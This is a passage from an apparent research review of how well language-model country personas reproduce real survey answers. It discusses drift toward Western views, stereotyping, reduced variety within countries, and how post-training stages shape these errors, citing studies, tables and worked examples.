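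Models can order countries well and still give ratings that are far from people's actual answers. Casual sex was one of the three questions they matched best, but on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, Chinese respondents averaged 1.51 and the models' answers for China averaged 5.48. On homosexuality, Iranian respondents averaged 1.60 and the models' answers for Iran averaged 7.75. These model averages include prompts that changed only the language, so they overstate the error for prompts that state a nationality. But even with a nationality in the prompt, some models never rated homosexuality below 5 for any country.

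Naming a country had mixed effects on answers about work. Gemini's forecasts improved a great deal on questions about putting work and material security first. In the older models, naming Japan made one answer less accurate. Only 25% of Japanese people listed hard work among the qualities children should learn, the lowest share of the 11 countries. Models prompted in Japanese chose it 51% of the time, and naming the nationality raised this to over 70%, presumably because hard work is part of Japan's image abroad.

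### Why Jordan gained more than Britain

GPT-5.4's forecasts reduced the gap by an average of 0.114 in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco and by 0.093 in India. The reductions were 0.025 in the United States, 0.018 in French-speaking Canada and 0.010 in Britain.

Naming the country improved the model's answers most for countries whose people differ from its defaults on several subjects at once, in ways that fit a familiar picture of the country. People in the Arabic-speaking countries are more religious and hold more traditional social views. In India, stronger religious belief goes with more emphasis on work and authority. For these countries, one broad shift improves many answers together. A model that already answers rather like a British person needs only a few small corrections on particular questions, and a general idea of Britishness doesn't supply them.

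The group with the larger gain can still end up with the larger gap. If GPT-5.4's default gap had been 0.45 for the Arabic-speaking countries and 0.28 for Britain (both figures are invented), these gains would have left gaps of about 0.34 and 0.27.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared how well a model's answers matched a country's people when the prompt was aimed at that country and when it was aimed at others. In English, Egypt gained the most from its own prompt (0.31) and reached a match of 0.48. The Netherlands gained 0.29 and reached 0.92, while Brazil gained only 0.02 and reached 0.40.

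Anyone who judged only by improvement when choosing a model to simulate Egyptians would probably make the same mistake and pick the wrong one. With a country persona, Gemini's answers improved three times as much as Claude's (0.059 and 0.019). But Claude started closer to people's answers, and its remaining gap was the smallest of the four models, at 0.291 compared with 0.309 for Gemini and 0.313 for GPT-5.4.

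### Whether models know more than they show

If GPT-5.4 can predict Russians' answers better than it can answer as a Russian, it seems to have information about Russians that it doesn't use in the role. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) called this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. In its tests, models were more accurate when they stated the percentage of a group that would choose each option than when they produced a series of simulated answers from the group.

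*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found the same with 59 economic questions from an American survey. Three chat models either estimated the percentage of people choosing each option or played respondents in an interview. Another model then sorted the interview replies into the survey's options. The average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.19 to 0.29 for the estimates and 0.37 to 0.46 for the interviews. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.27, which is closer to the real answers than the interviews were.

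A possible explanation is that a chat model plays a helpful assistant who is playing a respondent, and the assistant's character shows through. An assistant is also supposed to answer factual questions as well as it can, which would favour estimates. Grief-Albert and colleagues offer this only as one account, alongside a simpler one that chat models have lost much of the variety in their writing, whatever character they are playing.

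Results from the World Values Survey support the simpler account. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, told three open models to respond as a typical member of each of 66 countries and regions. They compared the percentages each model wrote out with the probabilities it gave the options when answering. The written percentages matched people better, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the probabilities.

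But when Liu and colleagues looked only at the most likely answer, the advantage almost disappeared. The written percentages were slightly better for two models and slightly worse for the third. Most of the difference was in how widely the answers were spread. Real populations are divided, but the models' own probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. The written percentages were spread even more evenly than real answers, which can help a score. With no country named, Mongolia was the second-best match among 66 places for one model's written percentages, largely because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly.

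So for these models, most of what looked like hidden knowledge was a willingness to admit that people disagree. That can't directly explain the results of Wedgwood and colleagues, whose forecasts and personas both gave a single answer. But their scoring may favour forecasts for a related reason. Take again the invented country where 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose the answers from 1 to 5. A forecaster who says 3 is 0.20 away from the population. Now suppose that a model plays one person from the same country perfectly, and that this person is equally likely to be anyone who lives there:

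$$0.1(0.5)+0.2(0.3)+0.4(0.2)+0.2(0.3)+0.1(0.5)=0.30$$

Each term is the share of people who give an answer, multiplied by that answer's distance from the population. The perfect actor scores 0.10 worse than the forecaster with the same knowledge, because a real person often holds an atypical view. GPT-5.4's personas were only 0.043 worse than its forecasts. Models don't pick people at random, and they tend to give the same answer when asked again, so this could account for some of the difference but probably not all of it.

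The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. Every prompt included an instruction to choose the option that "best matches your view" if unsure. When the task is to predict how an Egyptian would answer, "your view" can only sensibly mean the model's view of what the Egyptian would say. But after "answer as if you are from Egypt", it could mean the Egyptian's view or the model's own, and the second reading would pull the answer back toward the default.

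Models are also much better at identifying a result than at estimating how people divide. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, on a real citizens' panel that had recommended resuming construction of a plant. All six correctly identified the panel's recommendation when asked directly, but five of their six simulated panels differed significantly from the real one. The models could usually tell which of two groups was more in favour, but their estimates of each group's support were wrong by 10 to 32 percentage points on average.

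Hidden knowledge is still a reasonable explanation for part of GPT-5.4's forecasting advantage, which appeared in all 13 pairs. The evidence is weaker for models in general, since Claude showed no such advantage. A fairer test would remove the words about "your view", have GPT-5.4 play several hundred different Egyptians, and compare their median answer with its forecast.

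## Too small a shift, stereotypes and too little variety

Drift, overshoot and too little variety can produce equally large gaps between simulated and real answers, so the size of the gap that remains after a prompt names a country doesn't show which of them caused it.

### Measuring differences between countries

*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of whether simulated countries differ from each other as much as real ones do. It uses "flattening" for when the simulated countries are too alike and "caricature" for when they are too different.

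For each question, they average the answer shares of all the countries, giving each country equal weight. They then calculate how far each country is from that average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the Jensen–Shannon distance before the square root). The mean over countries and questions is the cultural divergence, CD:

$$\text{CD}=\frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{c\in C}D_{\text{JS}}\bigl(p_{c,q}\,\|\,\bar p_q\bigr)\qquad\qquad \text{CDP}=\frac{\text{CD}_{\text{simulated}}}{\text{CD}_{\text{human}}}$$

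Here *Q* is the set of questions, *C* is the set of countries, *p<sub>c,q</sub>* is the set of answer shares in country *c* on question *q*, and *p̄<sub>q</sub>* is the average of those shares over all countries. CDP stands for cultural divergence preservation. A value below 100% means flattening, and above 100% means caricature.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of people in country A and 30% in country B say yes to a question. The average is 50%. The divergence between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.0303, and country B's is the same by symmetry, so the human CD is 0.0303. If the simulated shares are 60% and 40%, the CD falls to 0.0073, which gives a CDP of 24%. The same arithmetic for other simulated panels gives:

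| Who answers | Yes in country A | Yes in country B | Error in each country | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 30% | | 100% |
| Simulated, too alike | 60% | 40% | 10 points | 24% |
| Simulated, too different | 80% | 20% | 10 points | 241% |
| Simulated, both too high | 80% | 40% | 10 points | 105% |
| Simulated, countries swapped | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 100% |

Three of these panels are wrong by 10 points in every country, so an average error score would rate them equally. CDP separates the panel that is too alike from the one that is too different, but it barely detects the error in the panel where both countries are too high, although that error could be drift if most Western respondents say yes. The panel with the countries swapped gets a perfect CDP despite the largest errors. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that CDP ignores direction and advise against using it as a general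 quality score.

The percentages also look more dramatic than the underlying differences, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of those differences. Halving the distance between the two countries left about a quarter of the divergence. In a similar test, Chae and colleagues took real World Values Survey answers from six countries and moved each country a fifth of the way toward the average. This left 0.8 of each country's distance from the average, and CDP fell to 62%, close to the 64% given by squaring 0.8.

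That experiment also shows why ordinary error scores fail to detect flattening. Moving the countries' answers closer together added an average Jensen–Shannon error of only 0.001, compared with a median error of 0.235 for the models' own answers. Giving all six countries their real average answers added only 0.022. The best simulation in the study had an error of 0.085, so a panel with no national differences would have had a lower error than every model.

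### Detailed personas that make countries alike

For the tests on models, Chae and colleagues used six survey questions, on subjects such as trust, abortion and national pride, for Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. They also used a 50-item personality test for Argentina, Australia and India. Four open models each simulated 300 people per country with three kinds of persona, all in English:

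- **Country only:** "an average human being" born and living in the country.
- **Short persona:** a one-line description from a public collection, with the country added, expanded into a character with a name, an age and a background.
- **Rich persona:** about thirty details, including job, religion, politics, personality and exercise habits.

The table gives CDP on the survey questions, with the average Jensen–Shannon error in brackets:

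| Model | Country only | Short persona | Rich persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 289% (0.402) | 99% (0.331) | 16% (0.339) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 461% (0.297) | 68% (0.181) | 28% (0.133) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 439% (0.247) | 61% (0.123) | 27% (0.085) |
| Llama-2-13B | 184% (0.251) | 44% (0.189) | 14% (0.224) |

Country-only personas mostly produced caricature and rich personas mostly produced flattening, and the personality test showed the same pattern. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rich personas cut the error to about a third of what it was with country-only personas. A developer who chose personas by error alone would pick the rich ones and lose roughly half of the real difference between countries. Gemma's short personas had a CDP of 99%, so they reproduced the amount of difference between countries almost exactly, but their answers still had a large error.

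Chae and colleagues point out a design problem in their rich personas. They drew the details from the same lists for every country, so a simulated Kenyan had the same chance of being religious as a simulated German. This very likely made the countries more alike. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of invented details more than of detail itself. Abels and colleagues, for example, simulate Moldova with personas built from the survey answers of real Moldovans.

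The caricature scores also need care, because a CDP of 439% may partly measure too little variety within each country, which is a different problem from exaggerated national character. A model asked 300 times to answer as an average Kenyan may give nearly the same answer each time. Suppose every simulated Kenyan chooses 5 on a ten-point scale and every simulated German chooses 6. The averages are only one point apart, but the panels have no answers in common, so each is 0.31 from their shared average. That is about fourteen times the real CD for the six countries.

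Caricature also affected Western countries. With Qwen3.5-27B and the country-only prompt, Kenya and Germany were both about six times as far from the average as in the human data, while the United States was almost three times as far.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found the opposite problem when it compared national averages using the European Social Survey. The model reproduced the order of the countries better than their actual positions. Its averages were too close together and all off in the same direction. This is compatible with the high CDP figures, since uniform panels can have similar averages and still not overlap. Adding socioeconomic details to the personas moved the simulated averages further apart but weakened their correlation with the real ones.

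*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) likewise finds that some models preserve a meaningful part of the differences between the 27 EU countries, but warns that a model can do this without getting each country's level right. Simulated Europeans therefore have some of the faults that people usually attribute to Western bias.

### Groups inside one country

A persona that gives only a country also hides the groups within that country. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, examined this in Singapore, which has Chinese, Malay and Indian communities and several major religions. They sorted 2,012 World Values Survey respondents into 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, or by a pair of these (Chinese Buddhists, for example). They asked models to answer 214 questions as a typical member of each group. An answer counted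 as correct if it matched the group's most common answer.

When asked whether taxing the rich to subsidize the poor is essential to democracy, people aged 25 to 34 most often answered 5 out of 10, while those over 65 most often answered 10. No single Singaporean persona can match both. Questions on religion divided the groups most and questions on trust divided them least. This partly reverses the pattern between countries, where models did better on religion than on trust. Knowing that Singaporeans are fairly religious may be enough to place Singapore among other countries, but it helps very little in predicting which Singaporeans attend services every week.

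GPT-4.1 gave a group's most common answer 57.4% of the time across the 48 groups Tan and colleagues used for testing. Seven smaller open models averaged 45.0%. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the open models did worst on Malays aged 35 to 44 (38.1%) and best on Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24 (48.9%). They also did better on Chinese Protestants (about 49%) than on Chinese Buddhists (44.4%) or Malay Muslims (44.0%).

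Young people and Protestants may be closer to the models' Western defaults. This is a guess, because Tan and colleagues didn't compare the answers with those of Western respondents. The ranking could also reflect how much text each group has online or how predictable its answers are.

Tan and colleagues also trained the open models on the most common answers of 50 groups. Accuracy on the other 48 groups rose by an average of 17.4 percentage points, which suggests that models can combine what they learn about, say, Malays and people in their thirties. They report that training widened the disparity between groups in the size of errors, but their measure is relative. Among the groups defined by age and ethnicity, the largest error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 and the smallest from 0.232 to 0.145. The absolute gap shrank slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070, but grew as a proportion of the remaining errors.

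The target itself is a larger concern, because a model with a perfect score would give every Malay Muslim the same answer to each question. It would replace a single Singaporean persona with 98 uniform groups, which is an improvement but still leaves out anyone who disagrees with their own group.

### Personas for particular people

A developer can base a persona on a real person instead of a group. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, did this with American respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona included up to eight attributes: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Two small models answered 31 questions with and without the persona, and the researchers compared each answer with the real person's.

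| Exact matches | No persona | Eight-attribute persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of the answers. The personas made almost no difference overall, and neither change was statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, personas significantly degraded performance "in many cases", but this overstates the results, because only a few groups show a significant drop. Results barely changed on most questions but changed a lot on a few, and the largest changes tended to be in groups with few people.

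Personas may have helped people on low incomes more than people with higher education. Exact matches for Americans on low incomes rose from 34.7% to 36.6% with Llama and from 36.9% to 38.5% with Qwen. For people with higher education, they fell slightly with Llama and stayed the same with Qwen. Perhaps the default already suited educated Americans, so a persona had more to correct for everyone else. These differences are small and could be noise.

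The study compared eight attributes with none, so it can't show whether fewer than eight would have worked better. Both models were also small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. But much richer personas have the same weakness. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites 19 experiments with "digital twins", simulated copies of particular people built from extensive data about them. The twins' answers varied less than the real people's and correlated with them at only about 0.2. Richer data helped reproduce differences between people but not their exact answers.

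Detailed personas therefore don't guarantee accuracy even for Americans, whose answers should be the easiest for a model with a Western default to predict. A developer who adds thirty details to a Kenyan persona may get a more convincing character but not a better estimate of what such a person thinks.

### Patience, generosity and trust

Most studies of drift use questions about values. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* instead repeated the Global Preference Survey, which measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours or punish unfairness. In one question, people choose between money today and a larger amount in a year.

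The study created a simulated counterpart for each of about 70,000 real participants in 74 countries. The prompt gave the participant's age, gender, region, country and self-rated ability, usually in the language of the original interview and with amounts in local currency. Seven models produced eight sets of answers, because GPT-4o-mini took the survey once in local languages and once in English.

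Within countries, the simulated answers correlated positively with the real ones in about 85% of cases, although the correlations were weak. For trust, the correlation was positive in 51% of cases, roughly what chance would give. Differences by gender, age and ability matched the real pattern in 77% of comparisons, but differences between cultures, such as between more and less traditional countries, matched in only 50%.

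Simulations can get differences between countries badly wrong. In the human data, people in richer countries are more patient, with a correlation of 0.63 between patience and income per person, but among the simulated users the correlation ranged from −0.29 to 0.29. GPT-4o did best overall, reproducing 13 of 35 published findings about countries. GPT-4o-mini reproduced seven in English and only one in local languages, but a programming error had discarded some answers of 0 in the local-language run, which may explain part of the difference.

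The simulated users also exaggerated some differences between people. Women in the real survey were more altruistic than men by 0.10, after adjusting for age, ability and country. In seven of the eight simulated datasets, the gap was between 0.24 and 0.45. The link between patience and self-rated mathematical ability was 0.03 among people and 0.17 to 0.29 in the simulations. A real woman's patience depends on many things, but a model given only "woman, 34, good at maths" has to base her answers on those few details. Adding details to the prompt could lead the model to use more stereotypes.

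The simulated answers also had far too little variety. On average, a simulated country contained only a quarter as many distinct scores as the real one. This is a crude measure, because an answer given once counts as much as one given a thousand times, and most of the scores combine several questions. Trust is a fairer test because it uses a single question with 11 possible answers. Even on that question, the most varied model used about seven of the 11 in a typical country.

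Simulations of rich countries were more accurate but had the least variety. Population size and the number of internet users made little difference to accuracy. A model can apparently have enough information about a country to get closer to its people's answers and still make those people too alike, so more information probably won't restore the missing variety.

### Americans who are too progressive

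Comparing simulated Americans with simulated people from elsewhere helps to tell drift apart from other errors. Suppose that Americans support some progressive policy more than Saudis do. Different errors would then produce different combinations:

| Error | Simulated Americans | Simulated Saudis |
|---|---|---|
| Drift toward American answers | About right | Too progressive |
| Countries too alike | Too conservative | Too progressive |
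| Stereotypes of both countries | Too progressive | Too conservative |
| The same lean everywhere | Too progressive | Too progressive |

*Beyond WEIRD* (2025), a study hosted by the London School of Economics, surveyed people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates about sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment, and gave the same questions to participants simulated by GPT-4 with similar personal characteristics. The human and simulated answers were reasonably similar on average in all three countries, but correlations between them tended to be weaker in the two Gulf countries.

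In all three countries, the simulated participants tended to be more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones, especially in the United States. Drift toward American answers alone doesn't explain this, because it should have left the simulated Americans about right.

Strategy&'s *Generative AI to augment behavioral research*, the research team's summary, adds that GPT was more likely to overestimate support for policies among Americans and to underestimate it among Saudis and Emiratis. The simplest reading is that GPT leans progressive everywhere, but the Gulf personas partly offset this by making simulated people more resistant to policy than real ones are. A developer who saw the weaker Gulf correlations and blamed drift might make the simulated Saudis more conservative, and so underestimate Saudi support even more.

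*Synthetic Policymaking*, a related study of the two Gulf countries and Qatar, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek with prompts ranging from a general description of the country to detailed profiles. The added detail seems to have mattered little. The simulated participants closely matched people's ranking of policies, and the general descriptions already did well on policy support. Rich personas may therefore be unnecessary for finding out which of ten policies Emiratis like best. But all the models' answers varied too little, so none of these prompts would give a good estimate of how many people strongly object.

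Prompts that ask a model to forecast people's answers can also produce stereotypes. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* asked models such as GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate statements about six moral values, including care, authority and purity. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the researchers compared these forecasts with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated overall moral concern in countries such as the United States and Canada, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The underestimates persisted when the researchers used local languages.

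Underestimating how much Moroccans care about purity looks like drift toward American values, assuming that Americans care less about it. But such drift can't explain overestimating Americans' own moral concern. Some of the apparent error could also come from the human sample, since the participants answered online and may have been more educated and more connected than their compatriots.

### Whether "drift toward the West" is the right summary

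Drift is a good description of models' answers on sexual and family morality for much of the non-Western world. For example, the models that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested gave answers for Iran that were far too tolerant of homosexuality. Vicario and colleagues found that models' answers for Western and non-Western countries were too similar on the same kinds of questions. Most of the error was in the answers for non-Western countries, so this flattening has a clear direction. The Indian personas whose answers correlated better with Americans' than with Indians' are further evidence of drift.

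Stereotypes are more likely where a country's reputation is more extreme than its people's views, as with the Japanese personas on hard work and the Indian personas on the importance of religion. Answers on sexual morality can also be stereotyped, as they were when Durmus and colleagues named Russia in the prompt. The error therefore depends on the gap between a country's reputation and its people's views, as well as on the subject.

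Simulated trust and economic preferences show little sign of a consistent Western pull. GPT-4o's simulated national averages for trust fell with distance from the equator (a correlation of −0.52), while real trust rises with it (0.28). An American default would more likely produce similar levels of trust everywhere than a reversed pattern, so the model probably lacks accurate information about which countries are trusting. *Answering the persona, not the person* reviews work by Boelaert and colleagues, who similarly found strong biases whose direction varied unpredictably from topic to topic.

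Too little variety is the most general of these errors. It appears in simulations of rich and poor countries, in the Gulf studies and in digital twins. Some of it may come from how developers turn base models into assistants.

"Drift toward the West" therefore describes only some of the errors country personas make, though it is still the best short description of their errors on questions like homosexuality and abortion in countries such as Iran.

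## What training does to the answers

The Western lean in a model's default answers could come from the text its base model learned from, the example replies that turned it into an assistant, or preference training. If it comes from the text, the base model should already answer more like Americans than like Jordanians, and later training should have little effect. If it comes from the example replies, it should appear as soon as the model has learned to imitate them. If it comes from preference training, it should appear later and grow as that training continues.

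All of these causes are plausible, and they may combine. Much of the training text is in English, example replies often come from an older chatbot, and the annotators who choose between replies are often American. Trying to separate the causes is still worthwhile, because a developer can replace a set of example replies far more easily than the text of the internet.

### Before and after post-training

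An early comparison comes from Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They tested nine open models: two small base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and seven post-trained versions of them. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. For each model, they subtracted its similarity to another country's people from its similarity to Americans. These are the results for Llama 2, in percentage points:

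| Country compared with the United States | American lead in the base model | American lead in Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models followed a similar pattern. Before post-training they agreed slightly more with Nigerians than with Americans, and afterwards they agreed more with Americans. Their agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, did not change significantly. Post-training therefore seems to have moved the models toward several Western countries, not just the United States.

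The shifts are only a few points, and some of the change may come from the models becoming more certain rather than more American. Durmus and colleagues note that preference-trained models tend to spread their probability less evenly over the options than base models do. A base model that gives every option a similar probability will best match whichever country is most divided, whatever its people believe.

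American annotators can't be the direct cause in most of these models, because GPT-4 judged the replies used in preference training for three of the four finished assistants. Its judgments may still have been similar to those of American annotators.

Another test by Ryan and colleagues, which measured comprehension rather than values, suggests that training on example replies can widen the gap between groups. The models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word, then tried to name the word. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. In one Mistral model, training on example replies raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Preference training changed these results much less.

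The example replies could also explain a finding that seems to contradict the American shift. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of preference training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled, though they mention this only in a footnote, without figures. They compared more preference training with less, while Ryan and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants. If the shift comes from the example replies, we would expect both results.

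Ryan and colleagues conclude that a model keeps its base model's preferences on subjects missing from preference training. They examined the reward model used to train an assistant called Starling, a separate model that scores replies during training. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. The reward model's ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with Americans' ratings in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling did not adopt that ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of other models built on the same base model, Mistral.

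### When a model's opinions change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four small Llama and Qwen base models and questioned them repeatedly during training to find out when their opinions shifted. They asked 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposing.

The example replies changed these stances quickly. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came within the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and replies, hardly became more neutral, but its probability of a supportive reply rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions about immigration, but the stances in their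 examples explain the difference. About 72% of the relevant WildChat replies were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two popular datasets and reported "minimal to no" further change. But in their own figures, one method (SimPO, a relative of DPO) raised the probability of a supportive reply on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Their explanation for the generally small changes is still convincing. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected replies differed in tone or length but took much the same position, so the model could learn little about values from them.

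The researchers checked this with pairs of replies that did disagree. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one reply supporting a position and one opposing it, and the researchers marked the same side as preferred throughout. When the preferred side was already common after training on the example replies, DPO strengthened it a great deal, raising support on immigration by 0.53. When the preferred side was rare, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward it. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model barely moved the model, because the method penalized departures from the starting model.

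A reply that suggests a grief counselor and one that suggests family prayers differ in values. Training a model on a simulated Jordanian's choices between such replies could change its values, while training it on thousands of choices between two equally secular replies would mostly affect its style.

Bhatia and colleagues didn't compare the models' stances with any country's answers, and a neutral reply about immigration isn't especially Western. Their results are therefore evidence about when opinions form, but only indirect evidence about drift toward Western values.

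### Where the variety goes

The timing is similar for variety within a country. Ziaei followed one model from its base version, Llama 3.1 70B, to the assistant Tulu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Those stages were training on example replies, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Each simulated user was based on a real World Values Survey respondent from one of 12 countries. The personas were about sixty words long, and all the prompts were in English. The six test questions covered the importance of family, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, whether men make better political leaders than women, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable.

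The table shows the share of exact matches and the spread of the simulated answers relative to the spread of people's answers. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Version of the model | Exact matches | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
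| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example replies | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version with extra training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Training on the example replies removed about half of the overall spread and added less than one point of accuracy. It also created a large difference between Western countries and the rest, which changed little in the later stages. Most assistants from other companies showed a similar difference, though the small Qwen model in the study hardly did.

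Ziaei calculated the spread separately for each question within each country, although the study's full title refers to "cross-cultural variance". The table therefore shows how similar the simulated Nigerians were to one another. It doesn't show whether they became more like Americans, since a panel could also lose this much variety by becoming uniformly traditional.

The spread results also make the base model look better than it was. Its average error was larger than that of any Tulu version, so some of its extra variety was probably noise. It also received the questions as plain text to continue, while the assistants received them as a chat. But Grief-Albert and colleagues also argue that base models are a better starting point for simulations that generate text, though their evidence covers only American opinion.

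### Training on real survey answers

For the last row of the table, Ziaei tried to teach the model real opinions by training the DPO version of Tulu 3 on 100,000 answers to 15 other survey questions. Each training pair consisted of a respondent's own answer, marked as preferred, and a different answer from someone else, marked as rejected.

After training, accuracy rose by 8.2 points and the distribution of answers moved closer to people's (the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55). But the spread of answers narrowed further, and for Nigeria it was only 11% of the spread among people, compared with 70–87% for the Western countries. Making the model choose its words more randomly didn't help, as only 3.7% of its answers changed at the highest setting tested.

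Ziaei also tried rewarding each of the Qwen model's answers according to how common it was among people in the same country. This favours giving the most common answer every time over reproducing the range of public opinion. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, and yes earns a reward of 1, then no earns 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A model that copied the real shares would average 0.87, while one that always said yes would average 1. After this training, Qwen's spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

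It is less clear why Nigeria lost so much more spread than Germany. Ziaei calculated how much spread would remain if a model gave every persona the average answer of the real people who fit it. For Nigeria the figure is 0.31, so Ziaei concludes that the model ignored differences that the personas described. But a model that picks each persona's most common answer can fall below that figure without ignoring anything. If 80% of devout people and 60% of less devout people choose 1, the two groups have different averages but the same most common answer. Nigerians may also have agreed with each other more than Germans did on these six questions, though it's hard to tell from so few.

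### Playing the side that training opposed

A country persona only works if the model can still depart from its default values. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested what happens to that ability when all the training favors one set of values. The study used 2,953 two-option questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 had written based on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One question is whether, when you disagree with a team leader, to defend your view or defer to the leader's experience.

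The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, each toward one side of one dimension. They then asked the models new questions, including some on work and family, two subjects left out of the training. In some prompts, they also described one side's principle and told the model to answer by it. A question counted as a success only if the model followed the instruction for both sides.

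A model could fail because it no longer recognized which answer fitted the principle, or because it recognized the answer and wouldn't give it. To separate these, Dierking and colleagues also asked which answer expressed each side. Finally, they gave the Llama models extra training on that recognition task alone. Averaged over the 12 Llama models, the results were:

| | Before training | After one-sided example replies | After recognition training |
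|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answer for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The 50% is guaranteed, because the average includes one model trained toward each side.)

The model recognized the answer in only a small share of the cases where it failed to follow an instruction. The recovery suggests that the training made the other side's values hard to reach but didn't erase them. But the recognition prompts and the instruction prompts had similar wording, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other.

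The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated replies from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the side specified in the instruction and 4 was neutral. When the instruction went against the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. So the Llama models that almost always picked the wrong option on a multiple-choice question could still argue for the specified side in prose.

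Preference training had similar effects, and how strong they were depended on how tightly it held the model to its starting point. In theory, reinforcement learning from preferences changes the odds of two replies, *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, like this:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2)}\times e^{\beta\,(r_1-r_2)}$$

Here *π* is the probability of a reply after training, *π*<sub>start</sub> is its probability before, and *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the rewards for the two replies. A larger *β* lets training move the model further from its starting point, so a slight preference in the data can make the model choose one reply almost every time. Suppose that two replies start out equally likely and the first earns a reward 0.1 higher. Its probability rises to 62% with *β* at 5, 88% at 20, and over 99.99% at 100.

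Dierking and colleagues saw this when they reversed some of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. When training constrained the models least, those trained on a 75/25 split chose the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). Models trained on a 55/45 split still did so on 70%. If three quarters of the labels in a pooled dataset reflected American tastes, the other quarter might therefore have almost no effect on the model's answers. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers reversed labels at random, whereas real minorities disagree on particular subjects.

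Personas can still work when a model has a strong default. DPO moved GPT-4.1 mini's default almost entirely to the trained side at every setting. Under the gentlest setting, the model still followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions, but under the harshest it did so on fewer than 25%.

Real post-training has many aims and is far less one-sided than the training in this experiment. Current assistants have kept much of the ability to answer from another point of view, since models rated religion about as highly as Egyptians do when the prompt named Egypt. The experiment suggests a possible cause of weak personas, but it doesn't measure how much of that ability ordinary assistants have lost.

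### Models that move in different directions

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) reports that post-training does not push every model the same way, which suggests that it does not simply teach Western individualism. The paper's scenarios set a local custom against a personal preference. At a meal in India, for example, a guest can wait for the host to begin or start eating while the food is still hot.

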